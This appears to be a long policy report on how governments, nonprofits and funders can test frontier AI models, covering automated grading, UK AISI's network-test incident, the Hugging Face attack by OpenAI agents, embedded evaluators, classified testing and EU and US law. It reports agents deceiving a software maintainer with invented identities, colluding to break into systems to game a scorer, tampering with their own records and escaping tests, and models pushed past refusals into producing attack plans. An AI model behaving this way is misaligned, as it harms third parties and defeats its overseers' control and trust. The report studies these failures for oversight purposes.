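Finally, someone has to act on the result. The developer decides whether to add safeguards if a model turns out to be good at hacking, or to postpone the release if it lies or does things nobody asked for. A tester without legal powers can only persuade the company in private or criticise it in public, and a bigger budget does little to help with either.

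### Using AI systems to test AI systems

Automated testing lets a funder buy more testing without hiring many more people. To test whether a model lies to cover up its own mistakes, for example, people describe the behaviour in a paragraph and write a scale for rating how bad it is. An AI model expands the paragraph into several hundred scenarios, such as one in which an accounting assistant finds its own error an hour before a deadline. A second model plays the customer and simulates the accounting software for the model being tested. A third model reads the transcripts and grades them. People then read the worst cases and a random sample of the rest, and rewrite the scale if the grader has misapplied it.

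Inspect, free software from UK AISI, runs tests on AI models. A tester supplies the tasks, a procedure for attempting them and a scoring method, and can then run the same test on models from different companies. Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates more of the process. People write short instructions, an "auditor" model converses with the model being tested and simulates any tools, and a "judge" model grades the transcript. Both programs are free, so most of the cost is model usage and the time of the people who check the grades.

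These costs can be large. In the summer of 2026, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts from the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Many were millions of tokens (fragments of words) long. A transcript of two million tokens holds about 1.5 million words and would take 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 of that length would take one person about 70 years of full-time work. The investigators instead used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, spending about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI over six days, or roughly $300 per transcript.

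The AI systems made mistakes that a careful person probably would not have made. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. When an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. The systems also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis for people to check.

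Small changes in the instructions also mattered. By a narrow standard, at least 20 percent of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. Under looser standards, which also counted some attempts to interfere with the scoring, the figure was about 50 percent. Because some of the agents in the attack were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the investigators were partly relying on that model to judge its own conduct. They did not catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

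Checking a sample helps less when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 20 of 10,000 transcripts contain a serious deception, and an AI grader catches 90 percent of these but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It will flag 18 real cases and about 100 false ones. People can read those 118 transcripts and throw out the false alarms. But the two cases the grader missed are among nearly 9,900 unflagged transcripts, and a random sample of 100 of these has only a 2 percent chance of including either one.

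Even automated testing needs some cooperation from the developer. OpenAI's filters interfered with the analysis until the company let the investigators use Sol without them. OpenAI also raised the investigators' rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. An outside group with $400,000 could have bought the usage, but it would have needed OpenAI to agree to both changes and hand over the transcripts.

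### What UK AISI found

One of UK AISI's tests is a simulated 32-step attack on a network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version did so in 6 of 10. These results show that the model can carry out the whole attack, but ten attempts per version are too few to show that the later one is better. If the two versions were equally capable, chance alone would split their nine successes at least this unevenly 37 percent of the time. More attempts would settle the question, and they would require little besides computing power.

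In July 2026 UK AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks, one old and one new, to compare the networks. The agents had open internet access to download tools, and UK AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions, in 10 of the runs, that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI has found no evidence of harm.

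Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates are weak evidence of how often either model would do this elsewhere. Some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. Other agents misbehaved even though they had everything they needed to solve it properly. UK AISI does not yet know when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

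Scientific American reports that UK AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. The incident was also a failure by the institute. The behaviour began on 25 July, but the security team did not notice unusual traffic until 28 July. It then stopped the runs within an hour. No one had built a monitor to watch the test as it ran. The institute admits it had judged open internet access safe enough for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

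The test was unsafe even though a government institute ran it. In response, UK AISI has announced tighter network controls, live monitoring and better checks that tasks are solvable, all of which a private tester with enough money could also buy. It has also asked METR, a private nonprofit, to review what happened.

### What METR and Redwood found

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs a model on the same tasks. In simplified form, it assumes that the model's chance of completing a task is

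p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50 percent. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model completes 80 percent of one-hour tasks but only 20 percent of 16-hour tasks.

In May 2026 METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Harder tasks would help, and money is nearly all that is needed to create them. Paying three experts $100 an hour to attempt each of fifty 40-hour tasks would cost $600,000, less than 0.2 percent of what Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026 alone. But such tasks take months to prepare, and models keep improving in the meantime.

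The Hugging Face investigation differed in that it examined something that had already happened. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a software store they all used, and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. About 700 eventually joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the automated scorer worked. They already had a way to generate the right answers, but believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never turned on such a check.

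Much of this was visible only because OpenAI shared the agents' raw reasoning, the text a model writes for itself while it works. The reasoning showed that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway. A list of their actions would have shown the break-in but not whether they knew it was wrong.

OpenAI limited the investigation. The three investigators agreed with the company on seven questions and a period of 18 days. They could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. They also could not run the internal model behind about 95 percent of the attack, which OpenAI had locked away. METR thinks a root cause investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This one began with two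 days on site. OpenAI twice invited the team back after it found gaps in the data, and the team received a much fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, although the private version had over 100. The investigators say the published report omits nothing important to their conclusions, except in the places they marked. They also say they worried while drafting about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in after an accident. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right to enter would have had less reason to worry.

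### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Unlike testers who get only a finished model and a few weeks, embedded evaluators could observe a model during training and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

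Six days later Anthropic named its first partner, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Their combined spending would average at least $400 million a year, about four and a half times UK AISI's budget. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what evaluators may see or how they should report it.

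The companies and the evaluators then argued about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had spoken of "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is reasonable for a security hole that a criminal could use, but much less so for evidence that a company ignored its own rules.

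Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly dispute them without revealing what they cover.

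Soni's *Anthropic accorde à un évaluateur externe de METR un accès* describes three levels of access at Anthropic. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. METR has the highest level, the only one with access like an employee's. Anthropic's other partnerships, including the one with Faculty, are at an early stage and have more limited rights. The Faculty partnership, which has $2 billion behind it, therefore has less access than METR, a nonprofit whose policy is to take no payment from the companies it assesses. This is encouraging for private funders, because paying the salaries of a group like METR lets it work inside a company without depending on that company for money. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic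 is discussing pilots with other nonprofits that would also bring their own funding.

OpenAI announced its first phase on 16 November, with four groups. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a separate subject:

- Apollo will look for signs that models try to undermine their own safeguards, and ask whether anyone would notice.
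- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will review the tests that OpenAI uses to catch deception and other bad behaviour.
- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help to monitor training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors will see "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code and training data. The terms vary between assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of unpaid work by staff whom OpenAI must approve. They will see at least one model used only inside OpenAI, but cannot publish results about it. The full findings will go to a safety committee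 of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under its terms, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. Readers who know that a company refused to hand over certain records can give the conclusions less weight, though they still don't know what the records contained.

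Critics soon pointed out that this was not what Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) noted that OpenAI would choose which staff Apollo could speak to, and that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. The blogger thezvi added in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that evaluators would have no access to Slack, where employees talk to one another, and that none of the four projects would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He still welcomed the projects, since nobody had forced OpenAI to accept them.

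Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also saw the terms as a retreat. They may have had a grievance, but even Transluce, which accepted the terms, says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI intend a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027, so the pilot may be a first step. But on 4 December EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, which might leave it unable to reach a firm answer.

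The table sets these arrangements beside UK AISI's.

| Tester | People and time | What they can see | What they can publish | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Over 100 permanent technical staff | Some unreleased models; cyber filters off | Its own reports, including one on its own failure | AISI |
| METR and Redwood, after the Hugging Face attack | Three people for six days | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, but not the main model | Findings, after OpenAI removes non-public information | Wijk and colleagues |
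| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Internal systems, but not customer data or model architecture | Findings without approval, with narrow redactions | Soni |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, from which OpenAI may remove confidential evidence | thezvi |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with raw reasoning, and selected tests | Results on released models only | Transluce |

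Private testers can sometimes see as much as a government does, and METR may now see more of Anthropic's daily work than UK AISI does. METR has also compared companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer shared its most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. Each developer decided which of that private information METR could publish.

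### Agreements rather than laws

UK AISI and the American centre also get their access by agreement. UK AISI, for example, has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind that sets out what both sides intend to do. The American centre, under an earlier name, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. European Union law lets officials demand access to some models, but neither the British nor the American government has given its testing body the power to do this.

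The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed in late September 2026, did not change this. The companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but the one-page accord does not explain how such reviews should work, so each company has negotiated its own terms. The table shows the results.

One advantage of a voluntary system is that a company that invites testers in may answer their questions more fully than one that a court has ordered to comply. OpenAI later gave METR and Redwood more data than it had at first, and nine of its researchers talked to them in some depth. But voluntary access depends on the company's continuing goodwill. This is true for governments too, although companies have more reasons to stay on good terms with a government than with a nonprofit. A government buys their products, decides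 on their planning applications and could pass a law if they stopped cooperating.

### From test results to ministers

If private groups can get similar access and run similar tests, a public institute needs some other justification. Geoffrey Irving gave one in *Why I joined AISI*, when he moved from Google DeepMind to UK AISI in April 2024. His two goals were to inform governments about AI risks and ways to reduce them, and to make it easier for society to coordinate on safer decisions. He thought researchers would find good technical solutions if they had enough time, but that their progress was too slow compared with progress in AI itself. Companies under competitive pressure were unlikely to provide that time by themselves. Governments could help them agree to provide it, but only if ministers understood the evidence.

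UK AISI is part of a ministry, so its researchers can brief officials without waiting for an invitation. Irving advised on diplomacy as well as tests, and went to the 2024 AI summit in Seoul as part of the British delegation. A METR researcher can publish a report that diplomats read, but is not usually with them during negotiations.

He credits UK AISI with a central role in the commitments from the Seoul summit and the earlier one at Bletchley Park. He was writing to recruit colleagues, and he had not yet joined the institute at the time of the Bletchley summit. Private testers sometimes reach politicians too. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has testified in the US Senate. But the institute can reach them every week, and can discuss findings that nobody is allowed to publish.

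The same connections help when a test reveals an immediate danger. After the July incident, UK AISI worked with GitHub, the website where the agents had been active, to remove what the agents had left behind and warn the people they had contacted. A private tester could have done that too, but UK AISI could also direct businesses to guidance and an early warning service from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the same government.

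A government that wanted only advice could save most of UK AISI's £66 million by hiring 20 people to read published evaluations by METR and Apollo. But these advisers would see only what the AI companies had allowed METR and Apollo to publish. If they had never tested AI agents themselves, they also might not have known to ask whether the agents' tasks were possible, or whether anyone was monitoring the network.

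## Tests that need classified knowledge or dangerous materials

A tester with full access to a model may still be unable to judge its answers. Suppose the tester asks it to solve a problem in nuclear weapon design, and it produces two pages of equations. They may be nonsense, textbook physics, or the correct solution, which government laboratories found in secret. Only someone who already knows the solution can tell which, and American law limits who may know it.

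### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 puts most nuclear secrets into a category called Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines the category as all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes only what the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category. It makes no exception for information that private people work out for themselves, which is why lawyers often call such information "born classified".

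A foundation therefore can't get around the law by hiring physicists without security clearances to work out the right answers. On the usual reading of the Act, their answer key would be Restricted Data as soon as they wrote it. The general classification rules, which cover most other American secrets, apply only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a private security company can study foreign hackers and publish what it finds.

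Some companies and universities handle nuclear secrets because they run the American weapons laboratories under contract, and many of their employees hold clearances. But the government chooses these contractors, and donors cannot buy clearances.

### The nuclear agency and Anthropic

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Its staff red-teamed the model, which means they deliberately attacked it to find weaknesses, in this case ways someone could use it to help develop a weapon. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed that no frontier model had run in a top secret environment before. The secure setting protects the questions as well as the answers, because a precise question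 can reveal what the questioner knows.

After a year of red-teaming, NNSA wanted to help Anthropic guard against dangerous conversations without telling it any secrets. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how the two did this:

1. NNSA wrote a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of classification that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it.
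2. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that labels conversations as they happen.
3. Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones, so that it did not have to show a security agency its users' conversations.
4. Anthropic ran the classifier on these prompts and sent NNSA the results. NNSA checked the labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process.

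The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were about weapons. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300, so perhaps 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless conversations would still have a 9 percent chance of flagging none in a sample of 80. In 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects, it would wrongly flag 3,000.

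Anthropic found false alarms when it tried the classifier on a share of its real traffic. Events in the Middle East had people talking about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running, but those prompts were deliberately alarming, and a real spy would probably be more careful.

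Anthropic published figures for the classifier but not for how much information NNSA's staff had obtained from Claude. It offered its approach to other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers. Any company that wants a similar classifier will still need NNSA to check it.

Relying on NNSA alone also carries a political risk. In early 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) pointed to NNSA's joint work with the company. A developer can find another private tester after a dispute, but no American foundation could replace NNSA.

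### Intelligence on attackers

Classified intelligence could also make cyber tests more realistic. An agency that has watched a foreign spy service break into power companies may know which steps the spies find difficult. The agency can then test whether a model would help with those steps, while a private tester has to guess or rely on published cases.

In June 2026 Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that told several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers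 "as appropriate".

Governments can also provide test targets that nobody else has, such as classified systems, which private testers cannot use without the government's permission. American intelligence agencies worked with Anthropic to test its Mythos model on classified government systems, and an official said the model found some vulnerabilities within hours, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*.

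Much of cyber testing needs no secrets, though, and companies have their own intelligence. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* describes a September 2026 report in which Anthropic said it had stopped several scientists from using Claude for research that might have led to biological weapons. Anthropic could see what those users were asking, while an intelligence agency might never have known about them. Governments are therefore better placed than companies to know about foreign spies, but they have exclusive power only over their own secret files and systems.

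Government bodies sometimes test models in ways that outsiders could copy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 without telling the companies. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that GAO ran one test on each model, two about bombs and two about attacks on the electrical grid. The tester overcame some resistance from all four models, and each produced a plan in less than 12 hours. Outside experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attacks would do damage.

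A private group with access to similar experts could have done the same. Four tests like these can show that a model gives dangerous answers, but measuring how much the model helps requires comparing people who use it with people who don't have it.

### Dangerous pathogens and private benchmarks

In biology, much of the relevant knowledge is already in published papers, and the law mostly restricts materials. An American laboratory must register with the government before it can keep "select agents", which are listed dangerous organisms and toxins such as Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. The FBI checks the people who will have access. The rules also cover genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. Universities and companies can register, so the law makes this work slow and expensive but doesn't reserve it for the state. Smallpox is an exception,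 because by international agreement only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, may keep the virus.

The danger of these organisms is a better reason than the law for testers to avoid them. Testing directly whether AI helps beginners make a dangerous virus would mean letting beginners try, and anyone who succeeded would have the virus and the skill to make it again. This would be as reckless for a government as for a foundation, so both need substitutes, such as written questions or lab work on harmless organisms that requires similar skills.

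Private groups have written some of the best-known sets of questions. Researchers at the nonprofit SecureBio helped create the Virology Capabilities Test, and the nonprofit FutureHouse created LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks such as working with protocols and DNA sequences. Anthropic ran LAB-Bench and about ten other biological tests on Claude Opus 4 in 2025, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). With these results as part of its evidence, Anthropic could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help, so it released the model with stricter safeguards.

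### A trial with 153 beginners

High scores on written tests don't show that a beginner with a chatbot can keep cells alive. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how beginners performed in the laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. From June to August 2025, they worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

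The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but no AI. Staff taught both groups to work safely, but otherwise gave them goals without instructions. Participants had to choose their materials from a list that included things they didn't need.

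The five tasks were modelled on reverse genetics, which means making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants first practised measuring tiny amounts of liquid. They could then attempt a core sequence of three tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. The fifth task was measuring RNA. The virus was harmless, and the researchers kept the tasks biologically unconnected so that together they did not form a recipe.

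Of the 77 people with language models, 4 completed the core sequence (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet only (6.6 percent). In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the internet-only group. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6 percent of the time. People with AI also tended to get further in tasks they did not finish.

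The researchers combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made a person 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made people somewhat less successful or more than twice as successful. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, which is another reason for caution.

Records of participants' activity help explain the small effect. Models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it was less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

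The trial was also too small. The researchers had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete the core sequence. Because fewer people finished, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent with 80 percent probability would take about 560 participants. Paying them for all 156 hours at an assumed wage of $25 an hour would cost about $2.2 million, plus laboratory and staff costs. Any of the larger private funders could afford that.

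A bigger trial would still leave out much of what a real attacker would face. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into a complete project. The models they tested are now more than a year old, and the researchers warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Someone will have to pay for new trials as models improve.

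The Frontier Model Forum, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, paid for the study through grants. The Forum represents the companies whose models were tested, and a finding that AI adds little is convenient for them. Employees of several developers also helped with the study's design and operations. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that approved publication.

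However, the study's methods limited how much the funders could influence the result. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The researchers did lower the standard for producing a virus after the study, but they did so before they learned who had been in which group.

### The price of secrecy

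Outsiders can't repeat a classified test or check it for mistakes, whereas anyone can download Hong and colleagues' analysis code and argue with their choices. If a secret benchmark contained impossible tasks, as ExploitGym does, only a few cleared officials could notice.

If the NSA tells a company that its model has crossed a secret threshold, the company may not learn which answers led to that verdict. Without knowing that, it has little idea whether to retrain the model, add a filter or dispute the finding. It could check the test's consistency by resubmitting an old model under a new name and comparing the two verdicts, but both could still be wrong.

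In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. She proposes assessments by federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already do secret work for the Pentagon and don't depend on AI companies for money. A second set of cleared experts could catch mistakes, though it would add some delay. But the centres depend on contracts from the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, so they might hesitate to contradict the agency. The public would still have to trust the centres' findings.

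Without public results, people can't tell which of two accounts of the Mythos tests is closer to the truth. Senator Mark Warner said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems". The official who described the same tests to the Associated Press said only that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities within hours, which did not mean it could exploit them that quickly. When the government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models that month, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives replied that the Mythos models were not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws. They could dispute this because many of them used other models for the same work, but experts without a clearance would have no similar way to dispute a government finding about a model's nuclear risks.

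Officials also withhold more than the law requires. The White House had not published its framework for testing frontier models when CBS News reported on it in September 2026, and neither the government nor the companies have to reveal who took part. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). GAO was more open. It withheld its prompts, the recipes and the names of the models behind each plan, but described what it had tried and how experts had checked the answers.

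Secret testing is also slow. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet two months after NNSA began testing its predecessor. In 2026 NNSA announced the first cloud system authorised across the agency to process secret and restricted data. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports that NNSA's head, Brandon Williams, said the government could not keep up with industry if buying technology took five to seven years.

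### Where private testers can work

| Kind of test | Main barrier for a private tester | What private money can pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Checking answers about secret nuclear weapon design | Law | Classifiers based on signs that the government agrees to share |
| Attacking classified government systems | Law | Attacks on simulated networks |
| Imitating a foreign spy service | Secret intelligence | Tests based on published attacks and companies' own records |
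| Working with select agents | Cost and registration; smallpox is closed | Trials with harmless organisms |
| Measuring beginners' laboratory skills | Cost | The whole trial |
| Asking written questions about biology | None beyond access to the model | The whole benchmark |

Governments have few people with both nuclear clearances and experience of testing AI models. They should use those people for the work in the top two rows, which nobody else can do. Foundations can pay for larger laboratory trials, and pay to repeat them with each new generation of models, without waiting for a government to start.

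## Requiring, inspecting and stopping AI development by law

A foundation can pay for an excellent test, but it can't make a company act on the result. Legislators can require action by giving officials the power to demand records, examine a model and keep it off the market. The European Union has the most extensive powers of this kind over frontier developers and has so far used only the mildest. The United States has no comparable statute, but in June 2026 its government caused two frontier models to become unavailable in a single evening.

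### The European powers, in order

The EU's AI Act covers what it calls general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of the most advanced models have extra duties. They must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, when they know they are developing such a model, assess and reduce its systemic risks (dangers serious enough to affect the whole European market), and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could only receive information and talk to companies about improving their practices.

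It has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. The table lists officials' powers in the order they would normally use them, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) and the European Commission's *Article 93*.

| Power | What it allows | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Demanding documents and answers | Several rounds of requests since 24 August |
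| Evaluate the model | Testing it directly or through appointed experts, with access that the developer must provide | None |
| Require safeguards | Telling the developer to reduce a risk, after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern | None |
| Restrict the market | Limiting a model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it | None |
| Fine | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | None |

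UK AISI has to negotiate for the access in the second row. Under the Act, a company can be fined for refusing the "requests" in the third and fourth rows. Officials may hold a structured dialogue with the developer before making a request, which gives the developer a chance to propose a remedy.

The 3 percent ceiling applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. Three percent of annual turnover is 11 days' sales, so if breaking a rule lets a company release a model two months early, the fine may cost less than obeying would have. Being made to withdraw a model is harder to budget for, because the company loses the European market until officials are satisfied.

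The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of the most advanced models got additional questions. In October the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems.

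The European Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic again on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them, and which had happened in Europe. A legal duty to hand over records is of little help if nobody kept any, and Virkkunen said the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

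Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The proceedings may depend on whether the Act covers the summer's incidents, which no court has decided. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Because the incidents happened during tests, legal experts think the Act doesn't apply to them, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the Act does apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. If the courts side with the experts, the EU will have strong powers over finished products but very weak powers over testing, when these agents did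 their damage.

The AI Office may also be too small. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. To evaluate a frontier model, the office would need much the same kind of scarce experts that UK AISI and METR are trying to hire.

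### American states and the Federal Trade Commission

American states have mostly passed laws requiring disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter usual reporting deadline of 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 covers audits, which California's law left out.

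Neither California nor New York requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model, and the penalties are tiny for a large company. One with revenue of $70 billion a year takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The disclosures probably matter more, because employees, customers and courts can compare a company's published safety procedures with its behaviour. An audit goes further by having an outside reviewer make the comparison. In the arrangements that METR, Apollo and Transluce have negotiated, this kind of review is still voluntary for the developer.

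The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can compel companies to produce documents and testimony. In September 2026 one of its officials confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. The FTC can bring a case for deception if a company's public promises about safety misled its customers, but it can't license models. It usually can't fine a company for the first offence, so it obtains an order requiring better conduct and seeks penalties if the company breaks it.

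### Why Fable 5 disappeared

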